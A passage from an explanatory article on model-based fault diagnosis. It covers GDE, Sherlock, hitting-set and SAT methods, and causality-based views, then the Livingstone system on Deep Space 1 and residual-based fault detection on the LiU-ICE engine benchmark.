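| X | 6 | M1 |
| X | 4 | A1 and M2, or A1, A2 and M3 |
| Y | 6 | M2, or A2 and M3 |
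| Y | 4 | A1 and M1 |
| Z | 6 | M3, or A2 and M2 |
| Z | 8 | A1, A2 and M1 |

The table shows what each result would mean. If X is 4, M1 is certainly faulty. If X is 6, {A1, M2} and {A1, A2, M3} become conflicts.

GDE also needs a probability for each candidate. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, and in this example each has a 1% chance of being faulty. Before any measurement, the probability that only A1 is faulty is therefore 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. Any particular pair of faults is 99 times less likely. After each measurement, GDE removes the candidates that the result contradicts and updates the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' rule.

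It measures the remaining uncertainty by entropy. If the candidates have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1, four have an entropy of 2, and a single certain one has an entropy of 0. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no measurements still needed to find the right candidate. For each wire, GDE works out the entropy that would remain after each possible result, and averages these figures according to how likely the results are:

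expected entropy after measuring x = Σ P(x = v) × H(after x = v)

The best measurement is the one with the lowest expected entropy.

After F is measured as 10 and G as 12, {A1} and {M1} are equally likely and by far the most probable candidates. If the others are ignored, the entropy is 1. X is 6 if A1 is faulty and 4 if M1 is, so measuring X would identify the faulty part, and the expected entropy afterward is 0. Y and Z are 6 under both candidates, so measuring either of those wires would leave the entropy at 1, and GDE therefore chooses X.

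The same rule chooses the measurements a sensible technician would make on a chain of parts. In an example from De Kleer and Williams, four inverters are connected in a row, the final output is wrong, and each inverter is equally likely to be at fault. GDE measures the midpoint, which halves the search. If the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, GDE measures right after it instead.

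The calculation treats all measurements as equally costly and looks only one step ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too long.

### A probable answer that is wrong

De Kleer and Williams ran GDE on the circuit with M2 and A2 as the real faults. M2's output is 2 too low, and A2 adds 2 too much, so the errors cancel at G. The most probable candidates changed as follows, where the figure for the Y measurement comes from applying the same method:

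| Latest measurement | Most probable candidates |
|---|---|
| None | no fault, 0.951 |
| F = 10 | {A1}, {M1} and {M2}, 0.323 each |
| G = 12 | {A1} and {M1}, 0.478 each |
| X = 6 | {A1}, 0.942 |
| Y = 4 | {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}, about 0.49 each |
| Z = 6 | {A2, M2}, 0.970 |

After the measurement of X, GDE assigned a probability of 94.2% to a fault in A1, which was working correctly. The pair that was actually faulty had a probability of less than 1%. Y was then measured at 4, which showed that M2 was faulty, since 2 × 3 is 6. It also showed that A1 had added its inputs correctly, since 6 + 4 is 10. With Y at 4, G could only be 12 if M3 or A2 was faulty too, and the measurement of Z pointed to A2.

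In the same paper, de Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when a candidate's probability approaches a threshold, such as 0.9. With that threshold, the search would have ended at A1, and the technician would have replaced a working adder, leaving F at 10. GDE's scores for the remaining measurements also gave little reason to continue. On its scale, where 0 is a perfect measurement and 1 a useless one, Y scored 0.90 and Z 0.94.

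De Kleer and Williams call the fault unusual, and under their assumptions GDE was right to rank a lone fault in A1 as the most probable diagnosis. A slightly higher threshold would have kept the search going, but only because of a shortcut in GDE's arithmetic. GDE treats a candidate that makes no prediction about a wire as though it had predicted the measured value. The paper also gives a fuller formula, which spreads such a candidate's probability over all the values the wire could take. With the example's 16 possible values, that formula would have given A1 a probability of about 0.996.

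These figures depend heavily on the assumption that components fail independently. A power surge can damage two parts at once, which makes pairs of faults much more common than multiplying the separate rates would suggest. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could allow for this but would need a great deal of data. They advise a higher threshold when a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. An easier safeguard in this case is to test the circuit again after the repair, because an unchanged output would show at once that A1 was not the cause.

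### Faults that cannot happen

Reiter's rules allow a faulty component to do anything, even something physically impossible. Suppose that in the simplified one-battery car from the first section, the headlights shine but the rear lights and the starter don't work. There are two minimal candidates. In one, the starter and the rear lights are broken. In the other, the battery is flat and the headlights have a fault that makes them shine without power. Each involves two faults, and the theory gives no reason to prefer the first.

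De Kleer and Williams address this problem in *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* with Sherlock, a successor to GDE. Sherlock gives each component several modes of behaviour, each with its own probability. An inverter can be good, stuck at 1, stuck at 0, or in an unknown mode that makes no predictions. The unknown mode covers faults that nobody has listed.

Their example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, with an input of 0. The output should be 1 but is 0. GDE would rate all three equally likely to be faulty. But if A and B nearly always fail by sticking at 1, and C by sticking at 0, then B and C are the likelier culprits. A's output should be 1 anyway, so its usual fault would not explain the wrong output, while the usual fault of either B or C would. The best place to measure is between B and C. After a second test, in which an input of 1 gives the correct output of 0, Sherlock assigns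 a probability of 0.45 each to B stuck at 1 and C stuck at 0.

Struss and Dressler (1989) also added descriptions of faults to GDE in *"Physical Negation": Integrating Fault Models into the General Diagnostic Engine*. Their program checks whether any of a component's known faults would explain the observations. If none would, it can conclude that the component works, but this is only safe if the list of faults is complete.

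A simpler remedy is to state what can never happen, for instance that a lamp never shines without current. This rules out the absurd explanation of the car's trouble without a list of all the ways a lamp can fail. *Physical Impossibility Instead of Fault Models*, by Friedrich and colleagues, shows that it can also save a lot of computing. When descriptions are written in Horn clauses, a restricted kind of if-then rule, the time to find a first diagnosis grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas with fault models it can grow exponentially.

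GDE also assumes that a measured value stays the same, a limitation that fault modes alone do not remove. The assumption excludes intermittent faults and components with memory, so diagnosing a spacecraft such as Deep Space 1 required methods that follow a system over time.

### Consistency or explanation

Reiter's definition requires only that a diagnosis be consistent with the observations. If A1 is abnormal, F can be 10, but it could also be 7 or 500, so the diagnosis removes the contradiction without explaining why F is 10.

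Abductive diagnosis, the kind that set-covering programs perform in medicine, sets a stricter condition. The system description and the assumed faults must together entail the symptoms. For the circuit, this requires knowing how components fail, because "M1 is abnormal" does not entail F = 10, whereas "M1's output is 2 too low" does if everything else works.

The stricter condition rules out more candidates, but it can also rule out the correct diagnosis. Suppose the only fault on record for these components is an output stuck at 0. Each multiplier then outputs 6 or 0, so F can only be 0, 6 or 12, whatever combination of parts has failed. An abductive program finds no explanation for F = 10. A consistency-based program still finds the same four candidates, because it doesn't use information about how multipliers and adders fail.

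The better approach therefore depends on how well people know the possible faults. Demanding an explanation removes many far-fetched candidates when a mature product's parts fail in a few familiar ways, but in a new design it may discard the real fault because nobody has described it yet.

The two approaches can be combined. Reiter's logic can include a rule that a faulty resistor is normally either open or shorted, which limits what "abnormal" means. Sherlock combines them through probabilities. It gives a candidate full weight if the candidate predicts the measured value, but divides the weight by the number of values the measurement could have had if the candidate is only consistent with the result. Candidates that explain the observations therefore rank higher, while the unknown mode still allows for unforeseen faults.

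### Too many candidates

The number of possible candidates doubles with each added component, so a circuit with 100 components has about 10³⁰. Fault modes increase the number further, because n components with k modes each have kⁿ combinations. Sherlock's designers tested it on arithmetic circuits of 400 gates with four modes each, which have more than 10²⁴⁰ combinations. Sherlock concentrates on the leading candidates, usually about five, and ignores any that are less than a hundredth as probable as the most probable one.

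Trying the smallest candidates first can take too long in a large system. Stern, Kalech and colleagues, in *Exploring the Duality in Conflict-Directed Model-Based Diagnosis*, consider a system of 1,000 components whose smallest diagnosis has five members. A program that tries every combination must first rule out all of the roughly 41 billion sets of four. Using conflicts avoids most of this work, but finding all the minimal conflicts and finding the smallest hitting set are both NP-hard, so no known method solves either quickly in every case.

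Stern and colleagues use a symmetry in Reiter's theorem to speed up the search. Diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and the minimal conflicts are also the minimal hitting sets of the diagnoses. In the arithmetic circuit, any set that hits the diagnoses {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3} must contain A1, M1, and either M2 or both A2 and M3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {A1, M1, M2} and {A1, M1, A2, M3}, which are the two original conflicts. Their program uses the conflicts it has found to look for diagnoses, and the diagnoses to look for more conflicts. It found smallest diagnoses with as many as 12 faulty components.

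Many recent programs use a SAT solver, which takes a formula of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis with Maximum Satisfiability*, by Marques-Silva, Janota and colleagues, uses a variant called MaxSAT. Some statements in a MaxSAT problem are hard, meaning that they must hold, and the solver satisfies as many of the remaining, soft statements as it can. For the arithmetic circuit, the design and the measurements are hard, while "M1 works", "M2 works" and so on are soft. The solver must drop at least one soft statement, and dropping either "A1 works" or "M1 works" is enough.

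This translation lets diagnosis benefit from decades of work on general-purpose solvers. *A novel SAT-based approach to model based diagnosis* reports finding, for the first time, the smallest diagnoses for every circuit in *ISCAS-85* and *74XXX*, two standard collections of test circuits.

Solvers can also combine several tests of the same system. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva point out in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2017) that practical problems often have many failing observations, and that analysing each one separately has drawbacks. A set of components may explain one failure but not another. In *Model-Based Diagnosis with Multiple Observations* (2025), Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues put all the failing tests into a single MaxSAT formula, so every diagnosis has to fit all of them. Their tool handles both circuits and programs,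 treating each program statement as a component. On the ISCAS-85 circuits it was generally slower than an existing tool, HSD, and located the faults in 6% fewer circuits.

No solver can reduce the number of diagnoses a system has. If a system has 20 conflicts of two components each, and no component appears in more than one conflict, it has 2²⁰ minimal diagnoses, or more than a million. *A Simple and Effective ASP-Based Tool for Enumerating Minimal Hitting Sets* (Kabir and Meel, 2025) compares programs that list every minimal hitting set, using 3,014 problems from circuits, biology and other fields. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, Kabir and Meel's program completed 1,948 problems and the best competitor completed 1,846.

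A technician rarely needs the full list. De Kleer and Williams expected most symptoms to come from one, two or three faults, and they computed only the more probable candidates. For very large devices, they suggested treating groups of components as single modules and looking inside a module only when a conflict involves it. In *Efficient Sequential Model-Based Fault-Localization with Partial Diagnoses* (2016), Shchekotykhin, Schmitz and Jannach use incomplete diagnoses to choose further measurements.

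### Diagnoses as causes

A diagnosis names the parts that may be responsible for a failure, so it looks like a statement about causes. Philosophers and computer scientists have a separate theory of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl gave it a mathematical form. Its basic method is to check whether changing something would have changed the outcome.

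*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) connects the two theories. It treats the contradiction between the description and the observations as the outcome to be explained, and the assumptions that each component works as the things to change. If dropping one assumption is enough to remove the contradiction, that component is a counterfactual cause. If other assumptions must be dropped too, and all of them are needed, it is an actual cause. Bertossi shows that the counterfactual causes are exactly the single-component diagnoses, and the actual causes are exactly the components that belong to some minimal diagnosis.

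The theory of causation also grades causes by responsibility. A component's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other assumptions that must be dropped along with its own. After the measurements F = 10 and G = 12, A1 and M1 each have a responsibility of 1, while M2, M3 and A2 each have ½. But in de Kleer and Williams's run, the real faults were in M2 and A2, and A1 and M1 were sound. Responsibility measures how few other faults a component needs to account for the observations, not how likely those faults are.

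The word "cause" therefore has two meanings here. M1 is a cause of the contradiction in Bertossi's sense, because assuming that it is faulty would resolve the contradiction, but it did not make F wrong. As the technician measures more wires, the two meanings apply to more nearly the same components. Once the technician has measured X, Y and Z, the only minimal diagnosis is {A2, M2}. Each then has a responsibility of ½, since neither fault accounts for all the measurements without the other.

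The connection lets researchers in each field use the other's methods. Bertossi and Babak Salimi had already used diagnosis algorithms to find which database entries are responsible for a query's answer. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues, 2026) uses responsibility to rank possible fault locations in a program, and tests each one by changing the code and rerunning the program.

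## Deep Space 1: diagnosis on board a spacecraft

The arithmetic circuit's inputs and faults stayed the same while the technician measured it, but a spacecraft changes constantly as its computer switches on instruments, opens valves and fires thrusters. To detect a failure, a diagnostic program on board has to keep track of what each part should be doing at any given moment.

NASA tested such a program, Livingstone, in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe launched the previous October to try out new technology, including an ion engine. Livingstone was one of three main parts of the Remote Agent, a software system. The planner turned general goals, such as thrusting for at most 12 hours, into a schedule. The executive sent commands to carry out the schedule, and Livingstone worked out the state of the hardware and proposed repairs.

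Controllers on Earth are often too far away to help in time. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, first tested Livingstone on a simulated mission to Saturn, in which the spacecraft had one hour to enter orbit. A radio signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so the spacecraft would miss its chance before controllers learnt that an engine had failed. Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault by shutting down everything inessential and waiting for instructions. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that engineers usually prepare a spacecraft to carry on through many different faults only for critical manoeuvres, because the analysis is expensive.

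### Components that change mode

Livingstone's system description gives each component a set of modes, along with the constraints that hold in each mode and the possible transitions between modes. A simple valve could look like this:

| Mode | Constraint | Possible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | No fuel passes | To open, on the command "open"; to stuck closed, by failure |
| Open | Fuel passes if it reaches the valve | To closed, on the command "close"; to stuck open, by failure |
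| Stuck closed | No fuel passes | None |
| Stuck open | Fuel passes if it reaches the valve | None |

Each transition has a rough probability, high for normal transitions and low for failures. Each component also has an unknown mode with no constraints, as in Sherlock.

The constraints use coarse values such as "zero" and "positive" instead of exact numbers. Engineers can therefore write them before they know the hardware in detail, and small changes to the hardware rarely make them wrong. The constraints also leave out distinctions that would not affect the repair. Bernard and colleagues describe a switch that sticks because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut. One "stuck" mode is enough if both faults look the same and have the same remedy. The description for Deep Space 1 had 57 components, including 12 power switches, the 12 sensors that report their positions,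 and 8 thruster valves.

### One cycle of diagnosis and repair

Working out the current mode of every component is called mode estimation. Bernard and colleagues illustrate it with a switch that fails to turn off:

1. The executive sends the command "turn off", and Livingstone receives a copy. From the previous modes and the command, it predicts that the switch will be off and no current will flow.
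2. A sensor measures 0.3 amps. Monitoring software converts this to "current is not zero", which contradicts the prediction.
3. Livingstone searches for the most probable set of transitions that is consistent with both the command and the reading, and concludes that the switch is still on.
4. It then searches for the cheapest command that would produce the state the executive wants. Here, that is to try the switch again.

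The ranking in the third step follows Bayes' rule, as in GDE. Williams and Nayak acknowledge that the probability of the observations is hard to estimate when a set of transitions neither contradicts nor implies them.

Livingstone tries the most probable set first, and uses the conflicts it finds to skip other sets that would fail for the same reason. It uses the same method to find the best repair, ranking repairs by cost instead of probability. In the simulated Saturn mission, the description had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 3 × 10⁴³ combinations. For each of seven failures, Livingstone found its diagnoses after checking 4 to 16 combinations, in at most 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time.

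### A valve that does not open

Suppose a valve controls the fuel supply to a thruster, and an accelerometer shows whether the spacecraft is speeding up. The valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sticking when commanded to open, and the thruster has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing. We assume for now that the accelerometer works and the tank has fuel.

The valve is closed, and the executive commands it to open. Livingstone predicts that fuel will flow and the spacecraft will accelerate, but the accelerometer reads zero. The valve cannot have opened if the thruster also works, which leaves three candidates:

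| Valve | Thruster | Probability before the reading | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck closed | Working | 0.0009998 | 83.3% |
| Open | Failed | 0.0001998 | 16.7% |
| Stuck closed | Failed | 0.0000002 | 0.02% |

All three imply zero acceleration, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

The executive still needs thrust. A second thruster can receive fuel through either an ordinary valve or a pyro valve. A pyro valve uses a small explosive charge, so it can change position only once, and firing it takes more power. Livingstone therefore recommends opening the ordinary valve. This should restore thrust under all three candidates, so there is no need to find out which one is correct.

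In the next cycle, Livingstone predicts acceleration again. If the accelerometer still reads zero, the accelerometer itself may be broken. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at the start, that single failure would be about 70 times as likely as separate failures in both thruster systems. But Livingstone follows only the most probable histories and extends them one step at a time. If it kept only the stuck-valve explanation after the first reading, it would now diagnose a second stuck valve.

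### The flight test of May 1999

The team could not count on Deep Space 1 to break down during the test, so it simulated failures by feeding false readings to the Remote Agent. The spacecraft's usual fault protection stayed active and would have shut the Remote Agent down if it had failed to deal with a problem quickly enough. The test scenarios included four kinds of failure:

- **The camera's power switch sticks on.** The readings show that the camera still has power after a command to turn it off. Livingstone recommends trying again, and after repeated attempts it concludes that the switch is permanently stuck. The executive drops the current plan, and the planner makes a new one with the camera left on.
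- **A device stops communicating over the data bus.** Livingstone traces the failure to the device's connection to the bus and recommends a reset, which restores communication.
- **A thruster valve sticks closed.** The spacecraft's orientation drifts in a way that points to one of two valves. Livingstone cannot tell which, but recommends a different method of controlling the orientation that compensates for either fault.
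- **A sensor gives false readings.** The description treats sensors as components that can fail. If a position sensor indicates that a switch is off while current is flowing through it, for example, Livingstone can attribute the disagreement to the sensor.

The first run began on Monday 17 May and was meant to last two days. The Remote Agent dealt with the stuck camera switch, made a new plan, photographed asteroids for navigation and started the ion engine. About 20 hours in, the engine was still thrusting when it should have stopped. Controllers gathered information about the problem and then ended the test.

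A six-hour run on Friday 21 May included three simulated failures and completed the remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues count all the experiment's objectives as achieved. The runs showed that Livingstone could diagnose and respond to failures with a flight computer's limited resources. However, the same people had chosen the failures and written the description, so the experiment was a weaker test of how Livingstone would handle unexpected failures.

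### A fault in the Remote Agent itself

The ion engine had kept running because of a programming error in the executive. Two of its threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time, had to exchange signals, but the programmers had left out a protection that stops one thread from interrupting the other at the wrong moment. If the threads ran in an unlucky order, they would deadlock, each waiting forever for the other. This had never happened during tests on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities.

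Livingstone could not identify this fault because its description covered switches, valves, sensors and other hardware, but not the executive or its threads. The unknown mode didn't help, because it only applied to components in the description. Livingstone also had no symptom to diagnose. It compared sensor readings with predictions based on the executive's commands, and the engine was thrusting as the executive had commanded. The executive had failed to send the command to stop, but only the plan showed that this command was due.

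Engineers on the ground used the plan and a record of messages between the Remote Agent's parts to determine that the software was still running and had not abandoned the plan, but had stopped carrying it out. They found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and wrote a correction. The mission's managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and they judged the deadlock very unlikely to recur during a six-hour run.

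A different software problem appeared on Friday. As the ion engine was about to start, a message carrying an important reading was lost before reaching the Remote Agent, so Livingstone's estimate of the engine's state became wrong. Its description allowed for broken sensors but not for the software losing a correct reading. The error was harmless, but the engineers still did not know why the message was lost when they wrote their report.

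Engineers could add software to the description. A rule that the executive must send each command by its deadline would have revealed Tuesday's failure, but it would not have located the error in the code, and someone has to think of such a rule first. The team had focused its formal tests on the descriptions of the spacecraft and tested the underlying programs mainly as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the programs themselves needed mathematical verification, which can cover orderings of events that never occur in ordinary tests.

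### Later spacecraft

NASA next flew an improved version, Livingstone 2, on the Earth Observing One satellite. Engineers uploaded it in September 2004, as Hayden, Sweet and colleagues report in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*. Livingstone 2 could give several ranked diagnoses and revise them if later readings favoured a different one. Its description of the satellite covered two imaging instruments and a data recorder, with 15 fault modes.

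Timing was a particular difficulty because a camera cover takes time to open and readings reach the software with a delay. A program that combines a new command with an old reading can detect a contradiction when nothing is wrong. The engineers therefore added temporary modes, such as "changing to imaging", so that Livingstone 2 could wait for the readings to settle.

This experiment also used simulated faults. A few of the satellite's components had actually failed, but the description did not include them. Hayden and colleagues had completed 8 of their 17 test scenarios when they wrote their paper, and had met no technical problems.

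They also use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to argue for the approach. As the lander's legs unfolded, a sensor probably gave a brief false signal of touchdown, and the software shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. A description that linked touchdown to altitude would have exposed the contradiction between the signal and the lander's height. But the engineers would have had to include that link. They had already identified the risk and written a requirement to ignore the sensor at higher altitudes, but it never reached the software's specification.

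The approach did not spread as its developers had hoped. James Kurien had worked on the Remote Agent. In *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, Kurien and Moreno (2010) reported that no spacecraft project had adopted Livingstone for regular operations after the two experiments, and that they knew of none that had adopted another program of this type.

One obstacle is the work of writing and checking the system description. On Deep Space 1, separate teams wrote different descriptions of the hardware for the planner, the executive and Livingstone, so no team had a full account of a part such as the ion engine. Even small changes required laborious checks, because different parts of a description could rest on conflicting assumptions. The team sometimes avoided a situation in flight rather than correct the description that covered it. Gupta, Abreu and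 colleagues report similar feedback from industry in *Automatic Systems Diagnosis Without Behavioral Models*, where the labour and expertise needed to describe components' behaviour can outweigh the benefits. Their alternative doesn't need these descriptions, but it can tell fewer components apart and so makes more wrong diagnoses.

Livingstone was the most stable part of the Remote Agent, with 85 of the project's 580 problem reports, and its description needed few changes. Cost was one problem, but the benefits were also smaller than expected. On-board diagnosis helps only if the description covers the fault that occurs, existing protection can't handle it, and waiting for controllers on Earth would do serious harm. Kurien and Moreno proposed estimating how much even a perfect system would have helped a past mission, and used the Mars Exploration Rovers as their example.

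Research has continued. Gomez, Hasnain and colleagues, in *Scalable Model-Based Discrete Mode Estimation for a Lunar Rover Power System*, wrote in 2026 that several mode-estimation techniques had by then worked in flight demonstrations, but that wider adoption required systematic comparisons of their accuracy and computing needs. Their own program, Mini-ME, does the expensive part of the reasoning before launch. It lists every possible combination of modes in advance, then updates the probability of each one during operation:

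B(S′) = η × P(o | S′) × Σ P(S′ | S, u) × B(S)

Here B(S) is the probability of combination S before the update, u is the command, o is the observation, and η scales the results so they add up to 1. The sum covers every combination S the system could have been in. Unlike Livingstone, Mini-ME doesn't discard the less probable histories, but the list can become very long in a large system.

Gomez and colleagues tested Mini-ME on a simulated power system for Endurance, a proposed lunar rover. The description tracked only the rates of charging and power use, each with four levels, so there were at most 16 combinations. When the researchers added an unexpected electrical load during a drive, Mini-ME detected that power use was higher than expected, but it could not isolate the part drawing the extra current.

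## A car engine: comparing measurements with predictions

Livingstone reduced its sensor readings to coarse values such as "zero" and "positive". Those are enough to tell an open valve from a closed one, but a pressure sensor in a car engine may read only 5% too high, and detecting that fault requires numerical readings. Control engineers have developed methods for this. Cars are a natural application because the law requires them to monitor themselves. Frisk traces the rules to California in *Diagnosis in vehicles and other applications*. They later spread to the rest of the United States, Europe and beyond.

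Linköping University in Sweden has built a public benchmark, LiU-ICE, for comparing such methods on a real engine. Its researchers ran a four-cylinder turbocharged Volvo engine on a test bench through a standard half-hour driving cycle with city and motorway speeds. Teams competed using the recordings in 2024, and again in 2025 with new test data.

### Four faults in the air supply

The benchmark covers the path air takes into the engine. Air passes through a filter and into a compressor powered by the exhaust gases. An intercooler then cools it, and a throttle controls how much enters the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds the cylinders. Eight sensors measure the air flow after the filter, the pressure in the intercooler and in the manifold, the throttle position, the engine speed, the intercooler temperature, and the temperature and pressure of the surroundings. Two more signals record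 the controller's commands for fuel and for the wastegate, a valve that lets exhaust gas bypass the turbocharger.

About two minutes into a drive, the researchers introduced one of four faults. Three were biased sensors, which made the reading for intercooler pressure, manifold pressure or air flow wrong by a fixed percentage, from −20% to +15%. For the fourth, they created an air leak by opening a valve on the manifold with a hole 4 or 6 mm wide. The engine's controller acts on the false readings, so a biased sensor can change how the whole engine runs.

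For the 2024 competition, entrants received eight recordings, one from a fault-free engine and seven with faults. Jung, Frisk and colleagues (2025), in *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data*, tested the six entries on 17 other recordings, mostly with fault sizes that the entrants had not seen. They kept the exact evaluation measures secret until afterwards so that nobody could tailor a program to them.

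The 2025 rules were public. Pill, Jung and colleagues, in *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = [(1 − false-alarm rate) + detection rate + isolation accuracy] / 3

The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free samples on which the program reports a fault, and the detection rate is the share of faulty samples on which it does. Isolation accuracy is the average probability the program assigns to the true fault when it correctly detects one. A program that never raises an alarm still gets a score of one third.

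### Equations with one to spare

A residual is a measured value minus the value predicted for it. When an engine runs steadily, all the air that passes the filter should end up in the cylinders, and the cylinders draw in an amount roughly proportional to the manifold pressure times the engine speed. This gives a simple residual:

r = W − c × p × N

Here W is the measured air flow, p is the manifold pressure, N is the engine speed, and c is a number fitted to data from a fault-free engine. If the flow calculated from the pressure and speed is 50 grams per second and the sensor reads 55, the residual is 5 grams per second.

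The equation holds only if the flow, pressure and speed sensors are accurate and the manifold is airtight. A fault in any of these can make the residual large. The equation does not use the intercooler sensor. If that sensor gives a false reading, the controller may change the air flow in response, but the flow and manifold pressure still satisfy the equation, so the residual stays near zero.

The same equation shows why a leak resembles a biased flow sensor. When the turbocharger raises the manifold pressure above the surrounding pressure, some of the air that passed the sensor escapes through the hole before reaching the cylinders, so the sensor seems to read too high. At low power, the manifold pressure is below the surrounding pressure, so air that never passed the sensor enters through the hole, and the sensor seems to read too low.

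Engineers find such checks by looking for sets of equations that outnumber their unknowns. The benchmark's system description has 94 equations and 90 unknown quantities. Any minimal set with one more equation than unknowns gives a residual. Software can find these sets by structural analysis, which is based only on which quantities appear in which equations. It therefore works without the numerical constants, which entrants did not receive. Jung, Frisk and Krysander (2024), in *The LiU-ICE Benchmark*, used structural analysis and found that all four faults can in theory be detected and told apart.

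### When a residual is too large

On a real engine, residuals are never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and the equations are approximate, so someone has to choose a threshold. The 2024 entry from Warsaw University of Technology set its bounds at two standard deviations either side of the usual value, and varied them with the engine's operating conditions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 5% of samples from a healthy engine fall outside such bounds. The benchmark records 20 samples a second, so each residual would give about one false trigger every second. The program therefore averaged its signals over time before making a diagnosis.

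The cumulative-sum test is a standard way to combine evidence over time. It keeps a running total S of how far the residual r exceeds a small allowance k:

S(now) = max(0, S(before) + r − k)

It raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h. The effect of a brief fluctuation on S fades, but a lasting shift keeps adding to it. A second total tracks negative shifts.

In this invented run, k is 0.5, and a fault raises the residual by about 1 from the seventh sample on:

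| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

With h at 0.5, the test detects the fault immediately, at sample 7, but it has already raised a false alarm at sample 3. With h at 1.5, it raises no false alarm and detects the fault two samples late. Raising h to 2.5 guards against larger chance fluctuations but delays detection by four samples. A threshold on single residuals does worse on these numbers. It would have to be at least 1.3 to avoid the false alarm at sample 3, and then only one of the six faulty samples would exceed it.

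The delays on the engine were much longer. A 2024 entry led by Islamic Azad University in Iran raised an alarm only after repeated threshold crossings, and it took 4 to 39 seconds to detect a fault on the supplied recordings. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning 2025 entry in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. It raised an alarm only when its detector had flagged 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds. It raised no false alarms on the supplied recordings, but it missed the 4 mm leak for about 24 of the 28 minutes it lasted.

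### Reading the pattern

One residual rarely identifies the fault, so engineers use several and compare the pattern of triggered residuals with a fault signature table. The table has a row for each residual and a column for each fault, with a 1 where the fault should trigger the residual and a 0 where it should not.

The University of Bergamo based its 2024 entry on such a table. Its program continually refits simple formulas that link the engine's signals, and treats a shift in their coefficients as a triggered residual. The first three residuals give this table:

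| Residual | Intercooler pressure sensor | Manifold pressure sensor | Air-flow sensor | Manifold leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| r₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If only r₁ triggers, the intercooler sensor is at fault, and if only r₂ triggers, the manifold pressure sensor is. But if only r₃ triggers, the cause may be the air-flow sensor or a leak, because a leak does not always affect r₂. Better thresholds cannot separate two faults that produce the same pattern.

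The team therefore added a fourth residual, which relates engine speed to manifold pressure. It doesn't use the air-flow reading, so a leak triggers it but a biased flow sensor doesn't.

Even with extra residuals, some faults may remain impossible to tell apart. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (2020) gives a larger table for a turbocharged engine, with 11 faults. With the original seven residuals, three pairs of faults have identical columns, and a throttle fault triggers none of the residuals. Adding six more separates two of the pairs and makes the throttle fault detectable, but the third pair still has identical columns.

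### Triggered residuals and conflicts

AI researchers would describe the same reasoning in terms of conflicts. Cordier, Dague and colleagues (2004) proved in *Conflicts versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* that a triggered residual corresponds to a conflict made up of the parts its equation relies on, so the two approaches reach the same diagnoses under certain assumptions. The same group's shorter paper, *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*, demonstrates this on the arithmetic circuit from the section on GDE.

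The circuit has three residuals. Both outputs should be 12, which gives F − 12 and G − 12. The third is F − G, which should be 0 because M1 and M3 both output 6 and M2 contributes equally to F and G. With the measurements F = 10 and G = 12, they come to:

| Residual | Parts it relies on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| F − 12 | A1, M1, M2 | −2 |
| G − 12 | A2, M2, M3 | 0 |
| F − G | A1, A2, M1, M3 | −2 |

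The two triggered residuals rely on exactly the two sets of parts that GDE found to be in conflict.

The approaches treat the zero residual differently. Control engineers traditionally assume that a fault always makes every residual that relies on the faulty part nonzero, so G − 12 = 0 rules out faults in A2, M2 and M3. Only A1, M1 or both can then be faulty. AI researchers do not make this assumption, which Cordier and colleagues call exoneration, so they also keep the candidates {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}.

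In de Kleer and Williams's run of the circuit, M2 and A2 were the faulty parts, and their errors cancelled out at G. A program that assumed exoneration would have cleared both at the start. Exoneration requires any fault on its own to produce a visible error and no two faults to cancel each other out, and that run breaks the second condition.

A small leak can violate the first assumption by leaving a residual below its threshold. The Bergamo table also depends on exoneration, because it rules out a manifold leak when r₄ stays below its threshold. Without exoneration, both the air-flow sensor and the leak would remain candidates when only r₃ exceeds its threshold. A high threshold makes exoneration riskier because more faults then leave a residual below it.

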